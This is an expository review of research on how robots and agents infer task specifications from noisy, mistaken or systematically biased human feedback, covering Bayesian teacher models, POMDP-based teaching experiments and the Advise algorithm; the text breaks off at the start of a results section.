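# Learning task specifications from noisy and mistaken human feedback

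## What does the robot have to find out, and why can it not take feedback at face value?

A person can teach a robot or software agent a task that its makers did not program by approving, correcting, demonstrating or explaining. The robot has to work out the task specification, meaning what the person wants, from these signals, although some of the signals will be wrong. Research on this problem in robotics and machine learning draws on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions, and on Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities in light of evidence.

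*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical teaching scene. A robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. The arm travels higher above the table than the person likes, so the person pushes it down. Because an arm with many joints is awkward to steer by hand, the push also tips the mug, which the person did not intend. A robot that takes the push at face value will carry the next mug low and tilted. Conventional controllers make the opposite error of treating the push as a disturbance, so the arm returns to its old path as soon as the person lets go.

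### Four ways to write down a task

A task specification describes what counts as doing the task correctly. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) points out that people have to supply it, because the agent can learn how to act but not what it ought to be learning. People commonly supply it in one of four forms.

The simplest task specification is a goal state. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), the task is a single position in space where the robot's gripper should end up. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) lays a grid with one-centimetre spacing over a 40 by 60 centimetre workspace, which gives 2,501 possible goals. The paper scores each goal by how well it explains people's corrections to the arm.

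A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour. Losey and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of features, such as the height of the mug above the table and its tilt. The robot knows the features and has to find the weights. It scores a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one piece of behaviour, by adding up the weighted features along the way. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) calls the reward function the most succinct and transferable description of a task, since an agent that has it can compute a new way of acting when the surroundings change. For example, once a person has pushed the coffee robot's arm closer to one table, the arm will also pass closer to a second one.

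A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. It doesn't specify the goal those actions serve. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states, in which at least three quite different reward functions explain the same expert behaviour, each placing the high value at a different state. Watching that behaviour, however long, cannot show which one the expert has in mind.

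The last form, a logical formula, sets conditions on the whole trajectory, for example "fill the mug before carrying it, and never carry it over the laptop". A trajectory either satisfies the formula or violates it. Formulas suit tasks whose steps must happen in a certain order, because such tasks are awkward to express as a single goal.

Whatever form the specification takes, the robot starts with a set of candidate tasks, which are the specifications it treats as possible. The set of all candidates it can represent is its hypothesis space.

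### What people give the robot to go on

The teacher is the person who gives the feedback or, in many experiments, a program that stands in for one. Teachers approve and disapprove, demonstrate, compare two behaviours, push the robot's arm, talk, and often do nothing. Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*, add gestures, posture and gaze, and propose that the agent treat them all as observations that carry information about the task.

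*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows how to combine such different signals in one calculation. It treats every signal as the teacher's choice from a set of options, each corresponding to some robot behaviour that a reward function can score. The table follows this account.

| Signal | What the teacher could have done instead | Behaviour that the choice stands for |
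|---|---|---|
| Approval or disapproval | Given the other answer | For "yes", what the robot did; for "no", what the teacher had expected |
| Silence, with an off switch in reach | Switched the robot off | The robot's planned trajectory, carried through to the end |
| Comparison | Picked the other trajectory | The trajectory picked |
| Demonstration | Shown any other trajectory | The trajectory shown |
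| Correction | Pushed the arm by any other amount | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Words | Said something else | Any trajectory that fits the words, all equally likely |

When a person compares options, the robot knows what the options were because it presented them. With the other types of feedback in the table, it partly has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. For example, someone who demonstrates how to carry a mug did not really choose among every path the arm could take, and someone who stays silent may not have been watching.

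### From signals to a belief

The method that most of this research shares is to avoid settling on one candidate task too early. The robot keeps a belief, a probability for each candidate task, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. To revise the belief it needs a teacher model: an assumption about how likely the teacher is to give each signal under each candidate task. Bayes' rule combines the two:

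P(task | signal) = P(signal | task) × P(task) / P(signal)

P(task) is the probability before the signal and P(task | signal) the probability after it. P(signal) is the same for every task and only makes the results add up to 1. The rule is easier to follow in odds, where the divisor drops out:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if the task is the intended one, divided by its probability if the task is not.

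Suppose the coffee robot has four candidate tasks, A, B, C and D, which differ in where the mug should go. It has no reason to favour any of them, so each starts with probability 0.25. The robot proposes one place at a time, and the teacher answers yes or no. The robot's model of the teacher has one parameter, the error rate ε, which is the assumed probability that an answer is wrong for the intended task. In this example, ε is 0.1.

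The robot proposes A and the teacher says yes. A yes has probability 0.9 if A is the intended task and 0.1 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 9. The odds on A rise from 1:3 to 9:3, which raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.75. B, C and D share the remaining 0.25. Later the robot proposes A again and the teacher says no. The likelihood ratio is now 1/9, which cancels the first answer and returns the probability of A to 0.25, so the robot has to ask again.

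Taking feedback at face value means setting ε to 0. A "no" to A then has probability 0 if A is the intended task, so the belief in A drops to 0. It stays there because the rule multiplies the contribution of every later signal by that 0. If the "no" was a slip, the robot has permanently ruled out the true task. If a "yes" to A follows, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, because no candidate could have produced both answers. With ε at 0.1, the same slip as the first answer lowers the belief in A to about 0.04, and three correct answers then raise it to 0.25, 0.75 and 0.96 in turn.

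This safety slows learning, by an amount that depends on the error rate ε. One answer multiplies or divides the odds by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 when ε is 1%, 9 when it is 10% and 4 when it is 20%. At 50% the ratio is 1 and the answer carries no information. In the experiments of *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), feedback contradicted the teacher's intention with a chosen probability at every step. Learning converged in both test domains when that probability was below one half. At one half or above, learning from yes-or-no feedback alone was not robust.

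A teacher model can be much more detailed than a single number. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald trained a neural network to predict when a person will step in, given the robot's trajectory and a candidate goal. They then applied Bayes' rule to its predictions, starting with equal probabilities for all the goals, so that the timing of a push became evidence about where the gripper should go. A conventional controller, which treats pushes as random disturbances, also has an implicit teacher model. As Losey and colleagues note, it assumes that the probability of a push doesn't depend on what the person wants. The likelihood ratio between any two goals is then always 1, so the robot learns nothing about the goal from being pushed.

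### Noise, mistakes and systematic errors

The calculation with yes and no multiplies one likelihood ratio after another, which is correct only if the teacher's errors are independent, so that an error in one answer does not make the same error more likely in the next. Whether they are independent depends on the kind of error.

Noise is random variation that averages out over many signals. A person who guides the arm towards the same spot ten times will sometimes release it a little to the left and sometimes a little to the right, but the average will be close to the spot. People's judgements also vary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects figures from work on training language models, where people choose the better of two texts. In one project, researchers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and in another,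 hired labellers agreed at almost the same rate. Some of that disagreement is presumably a real difference of taste rather than noise, but the figures still make it hard to defend assuming an error rate of zero.

A mistake is a single signal that the teacher did not mean to give or would take back on reflection. Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP*, recorded one when a person teaching a virtual robot which ball to move pressed the approval key while the robot was pointing out a ball that had no part in the task. Rare, unconnected mistakes do little harm in the long run, because correct signals outnumber them. They are dangerous in the short run, when the robot has only a handful of signals.

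Systematic errors go in the same direction each time. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an agent that learned behaviour which looked right only from the human judges' camera angle. More feedback from that angle would have repeated the error. People can also be wrong about what a correct performance looks like. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) reports on a coffee-making robot that people met outside the laboratory. Its designers had made it grip cups tightly, to hold them reliably, and take two at a time, so that a full cup would not be too hot. Some visitors mistook both behaviours for errors and, if asked for feedback, would probably have rejected them every time.

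In the four-task example, three wrong answers in a row about A reduce its probability from 0.25 to about 1 in 2,200. If errors are independent and occur 10% of the time, three in a row have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and the robot is right to be nearly certain that A is not the task. If the teacher misjudges A for a lasting reason, the wrong answers happen every time, and the robot becomes just as certain that A is not the task when it is.

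Human feedback can be systematically wrong even in ordinary tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm that sorted coloured shapes into holes, and told them to correct it whenever they saw fit. The researchers set the arm to succeed in 25% of trials for half the participants and 75% for the other half. People who supervised the poor robot did not correct 11.3% of its impending failures, compared with 2.8% for the good robot. They needlessly corrected 2.0% of its impending successes, compared with 9.8% for the good robot. The researchers had predicted the opposite for both kinds of error. They suggest that people give a clumsy robot the benefit of the doubt and hold a capable one to a stricter standard. They consider missed corrections more harmful because a robot that treats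 silence as approval will learn the failure as correct behaviour, whereas a needless correction still shows what the task requires.

### Two standard teacher models

The teacher model in the worked example has a fixed error rate, so every answer is equally likely to be wrong, however hard the question. This describes slips of the hand fairly well, since a teacher can press the wrong button at any moment. Woodward and Wood's virtual robot used a version of this model, with a fixed 0.5% chance in each half-second that the teacher would press the approval key by accident.

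The other standard model starts from the idea that people err more when the options are close. In the Boltzmann choice model the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward), where exp is the exponential function. The number β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the teacher picks the better option. With two options the formula becomes

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

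where the gap is the difference in reward between them. At β = 0 the teacher tosses a coin. For a gap of 1, the teacher picks the better option 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5. Only the product of β and the gap matters, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, and a value of β means nothing until someone has fixed the scale of the rewards.

One can derive the formula by assuming that the teacher perceives each option's reward with some random noise and picks the option that looks best at that moment. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the teacher's choices have exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. Wang and Fitzgerald's study of corrections uses a normal distribution instead, with an assumed noise level in place of β. As in the Boltzmann model, mistakes are then most common between options with nearly equal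 rewards.

The two models disagree most at the extremes, as the chance of picking the better option shows:

| Reward gap | Fixed error rate, ε = 0.1 | Boltzmann, β = 1 | Boltzmann, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 52% | 62% |
| 1 | 90% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 90% | 95% | 99.99997% |

When a teacher hesitates between two nearly equal paths, the choice is close to a coin toss, so the fixed rate gives it too much weight by treating it like any other choice. The Boltzmann model's weakness is at the bottom of the table, where a β of 5 and a gap of 3 put the chance of a wrong choice at about 1 in 3.3 million. A person who occasionally presses the wrong button will do so far more often than that, and the robot will treat the slip as overwhelming evidence. Jeon and colleagues show that in the limit of very large β, every choice becomes a hard constraint that the reward function must satisfy.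 The robot is then taking feedback at face value again.

A mixture of two models of the teacher avoids this. Kaufmann and colleagues describe one that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, in which the teacher follows the Boltzmann model 90% of the time and answers at random otherwise. Half of the random answers to a two-way comparison are wrong, so the assumed chance of error never falls below 5%, and no single answer can shift the odds between two candidate tasks by a factor of more than 19. Researchers often choose such numbers by hand, but they can also estimate them from data on the teacher.

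Keeping a belief over reward functions goes back to Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper. Earlier inverse reinforcement learning methods searched for one reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir replaced it with a probability distribution, partly because many reward functions explain the same behaviour and partly to allow for an expert who makes mistakes. They used a Boltzmann model of the teacher, in which an expert is exponentially more likely to take an action the more total reward it leads to. A parameter corresponding to β represents confidence in the expert's skill. They also proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss under such a belief is the one optimal for the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities.

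Their tests used simulated teachers in randomly generated worlds of 10 to 1,000 states. One kind of teacher had stopped learning shortly before it reached the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came substantially closer to the true rewards than the earlier algorithm they tested it against. The teachers' flaws were mild and systematic, and none of them made accidental errors such as pressing the wrong button. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) adopted the Bayesian formulation to choose which questions to ask a teacher, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still multiplies a prior over reward functions by the likelihood of what the expert did.

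## How can a robot recover after the teacher presses the button by mistake?

Woodward and Wood, at Harvard, designed a virtual robot that allows for teachers sometimes pressing the wrong button. The robot treats an accident as one possible explanation of every press and updates the probability of that explanation as the lesson goes on, instead of deciding immediately whether the press was genuine. Woodward's doctoral thesis, *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (2012), presents the same framework and experiment, and argues that a widely used formulation lets robot teaching borrow techniques from other fields.

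### Teaching as a partially observable Markov decision process

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes an agent that must choose a series of actions without seeing the full state of the world. In *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022) survey its uses in navigation, driving, grasping and work with people. They explain the model with a classic puzzle in which an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. The agent earns 10 points for opening the treasure door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time.

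After listening once, the agent can be 85% sure where the tiger is, but opening the opposite door would still lose 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5). If a second growl comes from the same side, the agent becomes 97% sure, and opening the door would gain about 6.7 points on average. Listening never earns points by itself, but a good plan includes it because it improves a later choice. A robot can benefit from questioning its teacher for the same reason.

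The agent updates its belief after each action a and observation o:

new belief in state s′ ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief in state s

The sum runs over all old states s and allows for changes in the world since the last observation. The factor in front of the sum is the likelihood from Bayes' rule, as in the four-task example. Woodward and Wood specified the parts of the POMDP as follows.

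| Part of a POMDP | General meaning | In the teaching experiment |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything relevant about the world, seen or unseen | The task, the teacher's reason for pressing or not pressing, the positions and lights of the balls, and the times of recent events |
| Actions | What the agent can do | Wait, light a ball or turn its light off, pick a ball up, put it down, slide it nearer to or further from another |
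| Observations | What the agent can sense | A press or no press in each half-second |
| Transition model | How likely each state is to follow another | The task never changes; the teacher's reasons for pressing come and go with set probabilities |
| Observation model | How likely each observation is in each state | A press is certain if the teacher has a reason to press, and impossible otherwise |
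| Cost | What the agent should keep low | Uncertainty about the task |
| Discount rate | How much less later costs count | 1, so later uncertainty counts in full |

### Three balls and one key

The robot appeared on a screen as a square surrounded by three balls. The teacher had a card with the goal, which was for one specific ball to end up a specific distance from another. The teacher could only press the space bar, which signalled approval of something the robot was doing or had done. Woodward and Wood deliberately chose such a poor signal so that the robot would have to work out from context what each press meant.

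Three hidden variables describe the task: the ball to move, the ball to measure from, and one of four distances. If a ball cannot be its own reference, there are 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 candidate tasks.

A fourth hidden variable represents the teacher's state of mind and can change every half-second. The teacher may be waiting, approving the ball to move, approving the reference ball, approving the distance, or making a mistake. The teacher presses the button in every state except waiting, so the robot can detect a press but not which of the other four states caused it.

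The fixed probability of a mistake, 0.005 in each half-second, means one accidental press every 100 seconds on average, and at least one in about 45% of one-minute lessons. The probability of a genuine approval depends on what the robot has just shown. When the robot lights the ball that the teacher has in mind, the probability of an approving press climbs from zero to 0.1 per half-second over two seconds. It stays there while the light is on and falls back over two seconds once the light goes off. After a press, the probability resets, because people typically wait one to five seconds before pressing again. The state includes the times at which the robot last lit each ball, because the robot needs them to apply these rules.

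### Entropy as the cost

Woodward and Wood wanted the robot to learn the task quickly, whichever task it was. They therefore set the cost equal to the entropy of the belief over the candidate tasks:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

where p is the probability of each task. Entropy is highest when all the tasks are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. With logarithms to base 2 it comes out in bits. The 24 equally likely tasks at the start have an entropy of 4.58 bits. If one task reaches 98% and the others share the remainder equally, the entropy is about 0.23 bits.

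Minimizing this cost function is enough to make the robot ask questions, without any rule for when to ask. If the robot lights a ball at the start of the lesson, it learns something about the task whether or not the teacher presses the button. If it does nothing, it learns nothing about the task, because any press must be an accident. To choose an action, the robot builds a tree of the actions it could take and the observations that could follow, up to 2.5 seconds (five steps) ahead. It takes the action with the smallest sum of expected entropies over the tree, then repeats the calculation half a second later. As soon as one of the 24 tasks has a probability above 0.98, the robot arranges the balls accordingly and displays "Final".

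The costs in an ordinary POMDP depend on the state and the action, whereas entropy depends on the belief. A POMDP extended to include costs that depend on the belief is called a ρPOMDP (Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi et al., 2025, *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces*). Entropy is easy to compute for 24 tasks, but a robot must estimate it from samples when the unknown quantity is continuous, such as a position in space. Common estimators take time proportional to the square of the number of samples. Benchetrit and colleagues cut this time by orders of magnitude by updating the previous estimate as each sample arrives instead of recomputing it.

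### How a press becomes a mistake after the fact

A simplified version of the calculation shows how the robot recovers. It covers only the choice of which ball to move, and it assumes that a teacher who sees the right ball approves it with probability exactly 0.1 in each half-second. Suppose the robot lights ball 1 and the teacher presses the button by accident.

If ball 1 is the right ball, the probability of a press is 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.105. If it isn't, a press can only be an accident, which has probability 0.005. The likelihood ratio is 21, so a press raises the odds on ball 1 from 1:2 to 21:2, which means its probability rises from 1/3 to about 0.91.

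The robot now works with ball 1, and the teacher, who has a different ball in mind, doesn't press again. Silence has a probability of 0.895 per half-second if ball 1 is right and 0.995 if it is wrong. Each silent half-second therefore multiplies the odds on ball 1 by about 0.90. The effect is small, but it accumulates:

| Seconds of silence after the press | Probability that ball 1 is right | Probability that the press was an accident |
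|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 13% |
| 5 | 78% | 25% |
| 11 | 51% | 52% |
| 20 | 13% | 87% |

The two probabilities add up to slightly more than 100% because a teacher can also press by accident while the right ball is lit. Just after 11 seconds, the probability that ball 1 is the right one falls below 50%. The robot keeps a joint belief about the task and the reason for the press, so later evidence against ball 1 is also evidence that the teacher pressed by accident.

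Woodward and Wood reported one such recovery. The teacher pressed the button by accident three seconds into the lesson, while the robot was lighting ball 1. The robot's belief in ball 1 rose sharply, and at four seconds it picked the ball up and began to explore tasks that involved moving it. No further press fitted those tasks. At 36 seconds the robot put ball 1 down and went back to looking for the ball to move.

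That is three times as long as the simplified calculation suggests. The likely reason is that silence is weaker evidence in the full model, because the probability of approval starts from zero each time the robot shows something new, and silence about one distance is little evidence about the other three. An average approval probability of 0.035 per half-second, instead of 0.1, would lengthen the 11 seconds to about 33. The robot also put a ball down only when it expected this to result in lower entropy than carrying on, rather than following a rule to drop it at 50%.

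Across the trials where teachers pressed the button by mistake, entropy rose sharply partway through the lesson, as the robot lost confidence in a wrong answer, and then fell again. Woodward and Wood also labelled every press in the experiment afterwards with what the teacher had meant. For accidental presses, the probability the robot gave to "mistake" was low at the moment of the press and close to 1 by the end of the lesson.

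### What happened with 22 teachers

Woodward and Wood recruited 26 people aged 18 to 31 and randomly assigned four of them to control the robot by hand. The other 22 each taught two lessons in random order, one to the robot with the POMDP and one to a robot that a hidden person controlled with a mouse. The teachers did not know which robot was which.

According to the teachers, both robots got the task right in every lesson. A correct model would predict this for the POMDP robot, since 22 lessons that each stop at 98% certainty would all succeed about 64% of the time. But the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 13%.

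Teachers rated the POMDP robot's intelligence at 8.26 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.30 for the robot under human control. Woodward and Wood describe the difference as not significant, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that all but one of the teachers rated the human-controlled robot at least as highly. If at least nine of the 22 teachers rated the two robots differently, the difference would be significant under a sign test, which considers only which robot each teacher rated higher. It is safer to conclude that people found the POMDP robot intelligent, but somewhat less so than the human-controlled one.

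The POMDP robot was also slower, although its entropy came close to zero within a minute in every lesson. The human controllers often displayed "Final" after a single press at the final distance, while the POMDP robot always tried other distances first and finished only after a second press. Woodward and Wood attribute this to the robot's stricter standard of certainty, and the simplified numbers support their explanation. Suppose the robot already knows both balls and has four equally likely distances left. One press raises the probability of the right distance from 25% to 87.5%, so a robot that stopped there would, by its own estimate, be wrong one time in eight. A second press raises the probability to 99.3%, which is above the 98% threshold.

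The comparison with a human controller does not show how much the hidden "mistake" value contributed. Measuring that would require a second POMDP robot with its mistake probability set to zero, taught by people who made the same mistakes.

### Where the model is fragile

Woodward and Wood set the probabilities by intuition, and the robot's recovery depends on them. If the mistake probability in the simplified calculation were ten times smaller, at 0.0005, one accidental press would raise the probability of ball 1 to 99%, and the robot would need 22 seconds of silence to return to even odds. If it were ten times larger, at 0.05, a press would raise that probability only to 60%, but the teacher would also have to repeat genuine approvals more.

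An error in the assumed approval rate causes the opposite problem. A teacher who approves the right ball and then looks away for 15 seconds produces the same record as a teacher who pressed by accident, and the robot in the simplified calculation would drop the right ball. The next section covers how much a robot should infer from silence. Woodward and Wood expected to replace their guesses with estimates, and were already fitting the model to logs of people teaching human-controlled robots.

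The model does not protect against systematic errors either. If a teacher misread the card, two approving presses for the wrong ball would be enough for the robot to conclude that it was the right one.

Planning also requires a lot of computation. Lauri and colleagues note that the number of action-observation sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four possible actions and two observations at each step, a five-step search covers 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences, and a ten-step search covers more than a billion. The number of candidate tasks also grows quickly. Woodward and Wood suggested setting a table through a chain of moves like the one in the experiment, but a chain of just three moves allows 24³ = 13,824 combinations.

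### The teacher as an agent with beliefs

In the POMDP, the teacher presses the button with fixed probabilities, but a real teacher watches the robot and reacts to what it seems to have understood. If the robot picks up the wrong ball after an accidental press, the teacher may wait in silence for it to notice, or may be especially quick to approve the next correct move.

In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) developed the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) for such cases. Its state includes both the physical world and a model of the other agent, which can contain that agent's own beliefs. They compare it with an ordinary POMDP in a tiger game where a second agent may also open the doors. The ordinary POMDP can represent this agent only as noise that occasionally moves the tiger, so unlike an I-POMDP, it cannot learn from experience how the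 agent behaves.

In *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*, Woodward and Wood proposed giving the robot beliefs about the teacher's beliefs, including those about the robot. They expected that a robot unsure of an earlier signal could then interrupt to say how it had understood the signal and ask whether the teacher had meant something else. After an accidental press, this could save half a minute of waiting. The robot could also tell a teacher who was labouring one point that it understood that point but was unsure about another, or correct a teacher who had misunderstood its question. It would often stay quiet, because interrupting a teacher who is giving useful information has a downside too.

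These were predictions about what the formulation would produce, and Woodward and Wood expected computation to remain a major problem. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) attributes the difficulty to three causes: the space of beliefs becomes huge, possibly infinite; the number of plans grows exponentially with their length; and nesting beliefs inside beliefs makes both problems worse. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) reduced the first problem by representing the nested beliefs with random samples. Sampling beliefs does not reduce the number of possible plans, but their approach as a whole also substantially reduced that problem. Woodward and Wood left open how many levels of belief a robot needs and what simple model to use at the lowest level.

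### From 24 tasks to 10⁴⁰⁰

Faster planning came largely from sampling. Newer planners simulate a limited number of possible futures, mostly the promising ones, instead of following every branch of the tree. Lauri and colleagues describe this as the main reason POMDPs became practical for larger robot problems. However, a planner with limited time can miss a good plan that looks poor at first.

Woodward later tried to do without hand-set probabilities. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two neural networks together in a small grid world where the task was to collect one of two kinds of object. Only the network acting as the teacher knew which kind, and the other, the assistant, had to find out by watching. In one version, each network could see only the neighbouring cells, and the two learned a form of question and answer that nobody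 had programmed. The assistant moved into the teacher's field of view next to an object, and the teacher stepped closer only if the object was worth collecting.

When ten people took the teacher's place, they scored 4.2 points per game with the assistant and 3.8 alone. In 12% of games, the assistant settled on the wrong kind of object and collected nothing else. Without those games the score was 4.7, about the same as with the artificial teacher. Woodward and colleagues attribute the failures to the assistant having learned to interpret one particular artificial partner. The games also lasted only ten steps, which left little time to recover. Learning a teacher model from a simulated teacher avoids guessing numbers like 0.005, but the model may still not fit people.

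In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work of this kind. No computer could list a probability for each house, so a neural network estimates how likely each of ten types of block is to belong at each of 1,100 positions in the grid. The network also predicts the person's next action, and a sampling planner uses both predictions to choose what the assistant should do.

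The choice of teacher model mattered here too. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a human builder with recordings of five people. The two models that only pursued the goal, one of them close to the Boltzmann choice model, predicted the recorded actions far worse than models trained to imitate them. Combining imitation with planning produced the best assistants. People who built with the resulting assistant needed fewer actions than they did alone, and rated its help at 3.1 out of 5, against 4.0 for an expert human helper. Several were impressed that the assistant removed other misplaced blocks itself after they had broken one or two. The assistant was recovering from its own error rather than the teacher's, but this relies on the same ability to revise a belief about the goal during a task.

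For simplicity, Laidlaw and colleagues assume in their formal definition that the person acts only on the goal and the current state of the world, although they found that a model with a memory of earlier events predicted people better. The I-POMDP proposal was also meant to capture teachers who adapt to what the robot believes, an idea that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) returns to. The robot's belief affects what it will do next, so the person's best action generally depends on that belief as well as on the goal. The robot in turn can interpret an action correctly only if it knows the person's whole strategy.

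Robots also still use entropy to decide when to speak. Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, in *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, note that earlier object-fetching robots either asked nothing or followed a fixed rule for asking. The cooking robot of Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, uses a language model to suggest which dishes a person might be making. It asks a question when the entropy of its belief exceeds a penalty for interrupting, which is high just after a question and then declines. It picks the question that should reduce entropy most. Woodward and Wood's robot had no penalty for interrupting the teacher, so it had no reason to limit its questions.

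*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) guards against overconfidence more bluntly, by capping the probability of any goal at 0.95. Its shared-control robot arm updates its belief by comparing a person's joystick movements with the movements that each candidate goal would call for. Because of the cap, the odds on a wrong goal never exceed 19 to 1, however long the misleading evidence lasts. In a study with 12 people, users spent less time steering than they did without assistance, and 11 preferred this method to the three alternatives. The cap is workable because the person keeps most of the control throughout and the robot never has to announce a final answer. Woodward and Wood's robot could not use the same cap, because it needs to reach 98% to finish a lesson.

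## How should approval, disapproval and silence be weighed?

The teachers in the three-ball experiment had a single key, for approval, but many other teachable agents also accept disapproval. The older practice was to turn the two signals into numbers, such as +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong", and feed them to a reinforcement learning algorithm, which tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most reward in the long run. This practice assumes that people give rewards in the way the algorithm is designed to handle, an assumption that Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal questioned in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*.

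In one study, 18 people taught a simulated kitchen robot to bake a cake by sending it positive or negative messages. On average, 69.8% of the messages were positive, and most people already favored positive messages in the first quarter of the lesson, long before the robot was doing well. Fifteen people also rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, apparently to suggest what the robot should pick up next, but the algorithm credited those rewards to the robot's most recent action.

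### Why treating "right" as a reward goes wrong

A learner that maximises reward can exploit a generous teacher. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train cartoon dogs to reach a house by a path without stepping into the garden. People rated single steps on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats, coded as −1 to +1. The researchers added up the ratings along a six-step loop that followed the path and cut back through the garden to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, with an average of +1.20. A reward-maximising dog could therefore collect more reward by repeating the loop than by entering the house. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days, and 24 of them still gave the loop a positive total.

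Inconsistent feedback can create such loops even where careful feedback would not. Extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if, roughly, they cancel out around every closed loop, and a few wrong labels are enough to break this condition. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues saw this in the video game Pac-Man, where the player eats food pellets while avoiding a ghost. When feedback was infrequent or inconsistent, a learner that added it to the game's reward moved back and forth between two neighbouring cells until the ghost approached. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier system that learned useful policies from consistent feedback but worse ones as the feedback became inconsistent.

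Someone also has to decide how much a teacher's "right" is worth relative to the task's own rewards, since the word itself doesn't specify a value. If winning the game is worth 500 points, a "right" could be worth 1 point or 100. If the value is low, the teacher has little influence, but if it is high, a single mistake by the teacher can outweigh a good deal of the agent's own experience.

### The Advise rule

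In 2013, Griffith and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Advise, which treats each label as evidence about which action is best. Its one parameter is the teacher's consistency C, the probability that a label agrees with the policy the teacher has in mind. In the notation used so far, C is 1 − ε.

Suppose the teacher has commented several times on the same action in the same situation. As with the yes-or-no answers in the four-task example, each "right" multiplies the odds that the action is optimal by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" divides them by the same number. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. Starting from even odds, the odds after all the labels are (C/(1 − C))^Δ, or, as a probability:

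P(action is optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" label raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.80, and a second raises it to 0.94. With C = 0.55, two "right" labels raise it only to 0.60, and reaching 0.94 takes 14 more "right" labels than "wrong" ones.

Advise assumes that C is known, so only the difference between the counts matters. Two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones have the same effect as 52 "right" and 50 "wrong". But a teacher who is correct 80% of the time would almost never split 102 labels so evenly, so such a split is a reason to doubt the assumed C. *Policy Shaping* left estimating C to later work, and *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) extended Advise to estimate it for each trainer during learning.

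Advise also assumes that the teacher has exactly one best action in mind for each situation, so a label on one action changes the probabilities of the others. The probability of each action is then proportional to

C^Δ × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

With four possible moves and C = 0.8, one "right" for "up" raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.57 and lowers each of the others to 0.14. One "wrong" lowers "up" to 0.08 and raises each of the others to 0.31. Disapproval helps less here because it leaves three moves to choose from.

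The agent also learns from the game's own reward, using a method that estimates how likely each action is to be the best. Advise multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If the agent's experience favours "left" over "right" by 60 to 40, and the teacher's labels favour "right" by 80 to 20, the combined probability of "right" is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 73%. Designers do not need to set a conversion rate between labels and reward, because the more certain estimate has more influence.

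### Results in Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in a small version of Pac-Man and in Frogger, where a frog has to cross a road without being run over. The teacher was a program given one best action for every situation. The researchers set how likely it was to comment and how likely its label was to be wrong.

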